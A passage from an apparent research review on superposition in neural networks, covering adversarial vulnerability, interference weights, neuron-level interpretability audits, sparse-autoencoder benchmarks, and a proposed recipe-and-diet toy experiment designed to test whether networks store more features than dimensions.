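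Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on four sets of images, with a narrow layer before the output. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, this layer had between 20 and 100 dimensions. Successful attacks had the predicted structure, so the account holds in networks with many nonlinear layers. But the researchers imposed the shortage of dimensions and treated the classes as the features, much as Liu and colleagues did with tokens. They also studied networks without the narrow layer, and argue that weight decay reduces the number of dimensions these networks use. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and say it adds to other explanations, such as misleading patterns in the training data.

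*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) makes the bolder claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, Gorton and Lewis changed superposition and measured vulnerability, then did the reverse. Making features rarer increased both, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed antipodal pairs, in which each feature interferes with only one other. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced the number of features they stored per dimension, and the average interference was about half that in ordinary networks. This second experiment is useful because it changes superposition without changing how rare the features are.

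Gorton and Lewis could run only half of the test on a real network. Nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in an image classifier, so they compared versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They also had no direct measure of superposition, so they used the error of sparse autoencoders. The more robust the network, the better an autoencoder with a given number of active directions reconstructed its activations.

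Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change to the network that would reduce this error, but one possibility is that robust networks discard fine detail and use fewer dimensions. Their activations would then be simpler and easier to reconstruct, even if the number of features per dimension used stayed the same. The result fits the toy model's prediction, but to tell the two explanations apart we would need a measure of overlap that doesn't rely on an autoencoder's error.

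### Interference weights

Superposition should affect the connections between features as well as the features themselves. If two features are stored in overlapping directions, the network's weights will connect them even if the connection serves no purpose. Researchers at Anthropic call these accidental connections interference weights. They make a network harder to interpret because a large weight between two features looks like a useful connection even when it is accidental.

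Anthropic (2023) had found patterns that suggested such weights in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer language model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features, such as one for Hebrew text, and calculated how strongly each feature raised or lowered the score of every token. They could interpret some of these weights, but many made no apparent sense. The weights they couldn't interpret also tended to differ between two models trained the same way with different random seeds.

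In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) tried to reproduce these patterns. They reinterpreted the 2022 network as an attempt to copy each of 100 features to its own output through 20 dimensions. Under this interpretation, the 100 weights from a feature to its own output are real, and the other 9,900 are interference. A histogram of the weights resembled the one from the language model. When they trained a second network from a different seed, the real weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

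They got this resemblance partly by choosing the settings. They stopped training early because the unfinished networks looked more like the language model, and longer training made the interference weights more structured. The simple model also made it too easy to tell real weights from interference weights. If the 100 arrows have length 1 and divide the space evenly, a typical interference weight is about 0.2, compared with 1 for a real weight, so size alone would separate them. In the language model, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size for some features, including one for base64-encoded text.

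To reproduce that overlap, Olah and colleagues untied the readout and gave the network a more complicated target, ReLU(Ax + v). They then searched for a matrix A that would produce a plot mixing real and interference weights. Two networks trained from different seeds also had to reach different solutions, but not completely different ones. A matrix divided into blocks met these conditions, but only before training converged.

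This shows that interference can produce the observed patterns, but it can't show that interference produced them in the language model, because the researchers would have kept adjusting the toy model until it matched. Olah and colleagues present the note as preliminary and ask readers to treat all its claims with low confidence. The note's definition of interference is more useful, and researchers can apply it elsewhere. A weight counts as interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss.

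In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) apply this idea to a one-layer transformer trained on text. They acknowledge that nobody had previously been able to identify specific interference weights in a trained transformer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Anthropic's researchers had found many weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens, and had suggested without further evidence that these were interference. Turner and colleagues score each weight in the small transformer by how much it changes the output and whether it helps or harms the model's predictions. This is a fairer test than matching plots, because a weight that looks accidental may be useful.

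### Neurons with one main job

The neuron studies of late 2026 seem to point the other way. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on the cutoff below which researchers ignore weak activations, and on what they count as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump.

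Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons that grow new branches during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy" and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the network had combined unrelated inputs to save space. Cammarata also argues that no later neuron uses the combination of car and dog neurons described in *Zoom In*, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

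A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the neurons of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied raised the loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features found by sparse autoencoders.

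*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes that this makes the networks clean. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A circuit with that many neurons is hard to follow even if each neuron is easy to describe.

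These measurements also help test the toy models' sparsity assumption. If each neuron stands for one feature, the features in Gemma 3 matter on roughly a fifth to a third of tokens. That is sparse, but much less so than the 5% at which five equal features form a regular pentagon. The comparison is rough because more abstract features may be rarer than neuron activations.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's calculation instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, so it has one coherent effect. Counting this way, they found, as mentioned earlier, that a neuron seldom has two unrelated effects at once.

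Shone and Dunlap's finding conflicts with some toy models of computation in superposition. In the network trained with the fourth-power loss, each neuron serves many unrelated features, so every time it fires it adds something to all their outputs. If language models worked this way, Shone and Dunlap should have found many neurons with several unrelated effects. But their finding depends on how completely their method translates a neuron's output into concepts, and small contributions would be the easiest to miss.

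### What clean neurons leave open

Neurons that each respond to a single feature don't contradict the main 2022 model. Its hidden layer has no activation function, so nothing makes one neuron's axis more meaningful than any other direction. The hidden layer resembles a transformer's residual stream, the shared vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also distinguishes superposition from neuron polysemanticity.

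If anything, clean neurons make superposition in the residual stream more likely. The vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained have 12 layers with 1,536 neurons each, all writing to a residual stream of 384 dimensions. If every neuron wrote a different feature, the stream would receive 18,432 features, or 48 for each dimension. The true number is probably smaller because neurons in different layers may write the same feature, and later layers may not need to read every feature. But unless there is a lot of repetition, the features have to overlap.

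Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where space is much scarcer, but not in MLP neurons. These neurons lie between the points where a layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also notes that one method for splitting a language model's weights into parts produced fewer active parts in its MLP layers than there were neurons.

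The neuron findings therefore weaken the case for using toy models to explain polysemantic neurons, which was the models' original purpose and the basis of their validation in 2022. The findings are also evidence against large amounts of shared computation inside MLP layers. They provide little evidence about whether the residual stream stores more features than it has dimensions.

Evidence against linear storage would be a bigger problem for the toy models, since almost all of them assume that features are stored linearly. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly the vector was added to the model's activations. Hewitt also found two vectors that each produced one task when added alone but an unrelated third task when added together. Neither result should occur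 if a vector's direction stood for one feature and its length for that feature's strength.

But the toy model can do something similar. In the pentagon, activating features 1 and 3 together gives the largest output to feature 2. Moving along a single direction can also change which output is largest, because the outputs start from different biases and grow at different rates. So features may be stored linearly even though adding a direction to the activations doesn't simply add a feature. Hewitt also trained the vectors to have these effects, and they may differ from the directions the model uses. Hewitt's results are a good reason to distrust simple predictions about steering, but they are weaker evidence about how the model stores its features.

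### Mixture-of-experts models

Elhage and colleagues also suggested that superposition might help explain why mixture-of-experts models perform well. Such a model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that chooses only a few of them for each token. For the same amount of computation, it can therefore have many more neurons than a dense model, which uses all its neurons on every token. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, mixture-of-experts models should have less of it.

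That prediction remains untested. Cammarata reports that neurons look roughly as clean in mixture-of-experts models as in dense ones, but this compares what neurons do rather than counting features per dimension. The comparison is also hard to make fairly, because inneratom-ai found that experts' neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting.

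The prediction also needs to specify where superposition should decrease. Adding experts to a model increases the number of neurons but doesn't widen the residual stream, so more neurons write to the same number of dimensions. A mixture-of-experts model could therefore have less superposition in its neurons and more in its residual stream than a dense model of the same width.

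## What would a less circular toy model look like?

A less circular toy model would leave open the questions that the 2022 design settled in advance, such as whether the network stores features along directions. The faults found so far suggest seven requirements.

- The loss should reward a task that depends on the features, not the return of a list of them. A reconstruction loss tells the network which features to keep and how exactly to keep them.
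- No single input should correspond to a feature. The network then has to work out the features for itself, as a language model does, and may settle on different ones.
- Real data should determine how often features occur and which of them occur together, because equal frequency and independence helped to produce the regular polygons.
- The network should be able to do well without superposition. If sharing dimensions is the only way to lower the loss, finding it tells us little.
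- The width should range from too small for one dimension per feature to more than enough. Superposition caused by a shortage should disappear when the shortage does.
- Researchers should repeat every measurement on untrained networks and on networks trained on shuffled data, because random directions and random layers already have some of the expected structure.
- Researchers should write down what each hypothesis predicts before training. They should also work out what the target rewards, since Bhagat and colleagues traced an apparent success to a term that nobody had meant to include.

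### Geometry that comes from the task

Besides their bag-of-words model, Prieto and colleagues trained two small networks whose inputs have no correlations to exploit. One learns the relative positions of the 1,000 most populous US cities. It receives arbitrary labels for two cities, turns each label into a learned vector, and chooses one of eight compass directions to describe where one city lies from the other, such as north-west for Seattle from Denver. No pair of cities appears more than once in the training and validation data, so the presence of one city doesn't help predict the presence of another.

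The network never receives coordinates, and the loss doesn't measure whether it outputs them. Prieto and colleagues fitted a linear readout to predict coordinates from the vectors of some cities, then tested it on held-out cities, where it predicted positions with an R² of 0.98. If the vectors contained no information about position, the held-out R² would be about zero or lower, however well the readout fitted the first group.

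The network also relies on these coordinates. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the coordinate directions and removed the information in the other dimensions, which make up over 90% of each vector, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, accuracy fell to 22%, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing evenly among eight directions.

The second network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. This is like turning a wheel with 113 positions, so a network can solve it by assigning each number an angle and adding the angles. The learned vectors contain sines and cosines of such angles, which place the numbers on circles. Accuracy was 94% when only these directions were kept and 3% when they were removed.

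These circles resemble the circle of months but have a different cause. Prieto and colleagues call a coordinate or an angle a value-coding feature, because the position along its direction gives a number. A presence-coding feature only indicates whether something is present. The months are presence-coding features, and their circle reflects which months occur together in Wikipedia, whereas the number circles reflect what the task does with the numbers and don't require superposition. A researcher can tell the two kinds of circle apart by checking whether the items' co-occurrence in the data has the same shape.

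Both networks learn a task, and neither receives its features as inputs. But the city result was easy to predict, because subtracting coordinates is the obvious way to compare positions, and Prieto and colleagues designed the task to encourage it. The experiment is good evidence that a task can shape geometry without help from correlations, but the network had far more dimensions than the two it needed, so the result can't show what a network does when it has too few.

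### Realistic statistics with the same assumption

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) addresses the feature statistics instead. Its data generator has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The most common features have a base probability of 40%, and the rarest 0.05%. About two thirds of the features are arranged in trees. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. The generator also adds weaker correlations across the whole set of features.

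The benchmark tests sparse autoencoders against a known list of features. The best type scored about 0.88 on F1, which penalizes both missed features and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Linear classifiers trained with the correct answers scored 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available and the autoencoders missed some of it. As the directions overlapped more, one type of autoencoder reconstructed the data better but recovered the true features less well.

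Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variation in the data but closely matched only three directions. This is another reason to be wary of using an autoencoder's reconstruction error to measure superposition, as Gorton and Lewis did.

For all its realism, SynthSAEBench produces every data vector by the same formula:

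a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength, which is usually zero, and b is a constant. The family trees and correlations change only which strengths are nonzero and how large they are. Even if that pattern is realistic, the features are still sparse and still add linearly. The generator can't produce a feature whose values lie on a circle, or two features whose combination points in a direction unrelated to either.

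It also draws the directions at random and nudges them apart instead of training a network to choose them, so it assumes superposition from the start. On average, a feature's largest overlap with any other feature is about 0.15, roughly what purely random directions would give.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state that linear features hold "by construction" and make this the point of the test, because an autoencoder that fails when its own assumptions are true is unlikely to work on a language model. That reasoning is sound, and it doesn't require language models to resemble the generator.

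The benchmark also reproduces several patterns seen in autoencoders trained on language models. For instance, the type of autoencoder that recovers features best isn't the one that reconstructs the data best. It would be circular to treat these matches as evidence that language models have sparse linear features, unless data built on rival assumptions failed to produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this comparison and name features on curved surfaces as one rival. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features, how much hierarchy or how much overlap would be realistic.

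### Networks with known intermediate variables

Another approach is to choose a task whose intermediate steps are known. Researchers can compile a program into a transformer's weights, but then the compiler decides where each variable goes. The models in InterpBench, a 2024 collection of partly synthetic transformers for testing circuit-finding methods, are instead trained to implement circuits that the designers prescribe. Both kinds of model are useful for testing interpretability methods, but they can't show how a network would arrange its variables without such constraints.

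Board games avoid this problem. A transformer trained on lists of chess moves can predict them better if it tracks the board, and the rules determine exactly where every piece is. In work described by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tested sparse autoencoders on such a model. The best ones scored 0.48 for detecting properties of the board, compared with 0.11 when the transformer had random weights. Linear probes trained on the known positions scored 0.98, so the transformer had learned much more about the board than the autoencoders recovered.

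Karvonen and colleagues also found that an untrained network isn't a sufficient control. At an early layer, the autoencoders scored 0.52 for reconstructing the board, but only 0.01 excluding pieces still on their starting squares, because it's easy to guess that many pieces haven't moved yet. Probes on a random transformer reached 0.89 for whether a player may still castle, which depends partly on how many moves have passed. A good design therefore also needs to check what someone could guess without the variable in question.

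Fact-storage models use arbitrary associations instead of features. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) pairs keys and values at random, then searches for the smallest network that stores every pair. Random pairs leave no pattern to exploit, so the network must memorise them. But storing more facts than dimensions isn't a sign of anything unusual. Giorlandino (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculates how many associations p fit in a single linear layer with d inputs and d outputs, if each correct answer only has to score higher than the others:

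p·log p = d²/2

The formula applies to wide layers. At d = 100, it gives about 750 associations, more than seven per dimension, without any ReLU. A count of stored facts is informative only if it differs from the number such a calculation gives.

The count may also include facts stored elsewhere in the network. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) measures how many facts a transformer can use when it contains a fact-storing layer. Under a looser test that required only 99% accuracy on the training facts, the transformer stored roughly two to eight times as many facts with the same number of parameters, probably because the attention layer had started storing facts too.

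A much smaller memory task shows why researchers need to know the alternatives to superposition. In *computation in superposition two handcrafted models*, Rick and Kyle trained a network to distinguish the full names of eight famous athletes, such as "Babe Ruth", from mismatched first names and surnames, such as "Peyton Ruth". They expected each of six neurons to respond to four athletes, so that a famous name would activate three neurons and a mismatched name would activate fewer.

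The trained network did this only in part. Some of its neurons instead used a trick that gives each first name an arbitrary number and the matching surname its negative, so only a matching pair adds up to zero. With this trick, two neurons can recognise any number of people, as long as no name belongs to two of them. Someone who saw only that a few neurons had memorised many names could have attributed this to superposition. The trick discards the person's identity, so it would be less useful if a later layer needed that information.

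*Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a network trained to compute the AND of every pair of its Boolean inputs. Hänni and colleagues had designed a solution in which each neuron helps with only some of the pairs. The trained network also shared neurons between ANDs, but contrary to that theory, every neuron contributed to every output. The loss still scored each AND separately, so the experiment tests how a network shares neurons more than whether it would learn to compute those functions without being scored on them.

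Shai and colleagues came closer to a full test with their hidden processes. They calculated the rival predictions of 10 and 242 dimensions before looking at the trained networks. They also measured the networks at initialization. At that point it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the processes' subspaces overlapped heavily, so the compact, nearly perpendicular arrangement came from training.

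Ehrlich and colleagues likewise hypothesized that, when processes influence each other, a network will need *at most* as many dimensions as tracking each process separately would take. A network that represented the processes in fewer dimensions would also satisfy this hypothesis, so testing for superposition would require predicting a minimum as well.

| Design | What the loss rewards | Are the features inputs? | Source of statistics | Space available |
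|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Returning each word | Yes | Wikipedia | Scarce for most words |
| City map | Naming a compass direction | No | Real city positions | Ample |
| Chess transformer | Predicting moves | No | Chess games | Not varied |
| Famous names | Recognising a pair | Names are, pairs aren't | Invented | Two or six neurons |
| Pairwise ANDs | Returning each AND | Yes | Invented | Scarce |
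| Hidden processes | Predicting the next token | No | Invented | Ample |

None of these designs combines a task, hidden features and real statistics with widths on both sides of the point where space runs out.

### A proposal: recipes and diets

The experiment proposed here adapts the city map to a case with many sparse features. It uses 10,000 real recipes, limited to 200 common ingredients, with about ten ingredients per recipe, and 2,000 invented diets, each of which forbids ten ingredients chosen at random. The network receives an arbitrary label for a recipe and another for a diet, and answers whether the diet allows the recipe. If all ingredients were equally common and independent, about 60% of the answers would be yes (0.95¹⁰).

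The network gives each recipe label a learned vector of m numbers. A layer of ReLU neurons combines this vector with a much wider one for the diet and produces the answer. Training uses half the recipe-diet combinations, and the test uses the rest. To do well on the test, the network has to learn something general about each recipe from that recipe's answers for other diets.

No label stands for an ingredient, and no answer depends on only one ingredient. There is also no linear encoder, so training can put each recipe's vector anywhere, and the results could contradict the idea that a recipe is stored as a sum of ingredient directions. The researchers would limit the length of the vectors and add a little noise to them during training, because otherwise the network might encode a whole ingredient list in the decimal places of one number.

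The width m would range from 5 to 400. At 200 or more, every ingredient could have its own dimension. The earlier formula for the width at which a network can represent all its features, E·log(n/E), gives about 30 here, times a constant of order one. The formula assumes a different loss, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the most informative widths are between about 30 and 200.

After training, the researchers would fit half of the recipe vectors as sums of ingredient directions and test whether the same directions predict the other half. They would then check whether the network uses these directions by subtracting them one at a time. Subtracting the butter direction from a recipe with butter should change the answer from no to yes for diets that forbid butter but none of the recipe's other ingredients, and leave all other answers unchanged. An ingredient would count as stored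 if this worked in 90% of cases, even in recipes without the ingredients that usually appear with it. Including those recipes guards against the "Beatles" problem, where the network recovered a word mainly from related words.

The researchers would fix the interpretation in advance. At m = 40, for example, it might be as follows.

| Conclusion | Do ingredient directions predict held-out vectors? | Ingredients stored | With ingredients shuffled |
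|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Yes | At least 80 | Still more than 40 |
| Low-rank sharing | Yes | Fewer than 40, though edits often work in typical recipes | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Neither: common ingredients only | Yes, for about 40 ingredients | About 40, in nearly perpendicular directions | Little change |
| Neither: something else stored | No, despite accurate answers | Few | No firm prediction |

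In the last case, the network might have stored the type of dish or found a shortcut like the one for famous names. Results that fit none of the rows would count as mixed. Prieto and colleagues found both superposition that needs a ReLU and low-rank sharing in the same network, so a mixed result is quite likely.

The researchers would shuffle the ingredients by reassigning each one to random recipes, keeping its overall frequency, and then recalculate the answers. This removes the correlations that low-rank sharing depends on. As a second control, they would shuffle the answers. Any ingredient directions they still found would be artefacts of the method. Untrained recipe vectors should also yield no ingredient directions, because they are random and contain no information about ingredients.

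A further control would build each recipe's vector from random ingredient directions and train only the rest of the network. If that worked as well as full training, learning the directions would have contributed little. Before training, the researchers could also calculate the best accuracy from knowing only the 40 most common ingredients, and the accuracy from the 40 strongest principal components of the ingredient table, as baselines. They would report all their runs, not just the best.

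This design is still partly circular, because the researchers choose ingredients as the candidate features and define the diets by them. Random diets also reward the network for telling butter from milk, whereas a realistic diet, such as one that forbids all dairy products, doesn't. The researchers should try both kinds. If random diets led to superposition and realistic ones to low-rank sharing, the outcome would depend on the choice of task. The experiment also can't show whether a language model's features are sparse, because its data is already sparse, with each recipe containing few of the 200 ingredients.

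### The cost of realism

A model that met every requirement might be too complex to analyse, which would defeat the purpose of a toy model. McGrath could write an exact formula for the loss with two features in one dimension, but nobody could do this for the recipe network. If it stored 80 ingredients in 40 dimensions, we could observe this but might not be able to explain it.

Even very simple networks are hard to explain fully. In their 50-neuron network, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that neurons serving more features have smaller weights, and that this relationship accounts for about 67% of the variation in the large weights. But the best weights vary almost as much in a code where every neuron serves the same number of features, and the researchers don't know why. They also leave open whether anyone could work out the solution of a similar network with several layers.

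This objection is strongest against replacing the simple models entirely. Researchers can compare hypotheses about a network without fully explaining it, and Shai and colleagues could tell theirs apart largely by counting dimensions. Researchers could also move from the 2022 model to the recipe network one change at a time. They could first train the old autoencoder on real ingredient lists, then replace its linear encoder with free recipe vectors, and finally replace the reconstruction loss with the diet questions. If the network stopped storing extra ingredients at the last step, the reconstruction loss would be the likely cause of the extra storage. The researchers could then look for an explanation in a smaller model with only that change.
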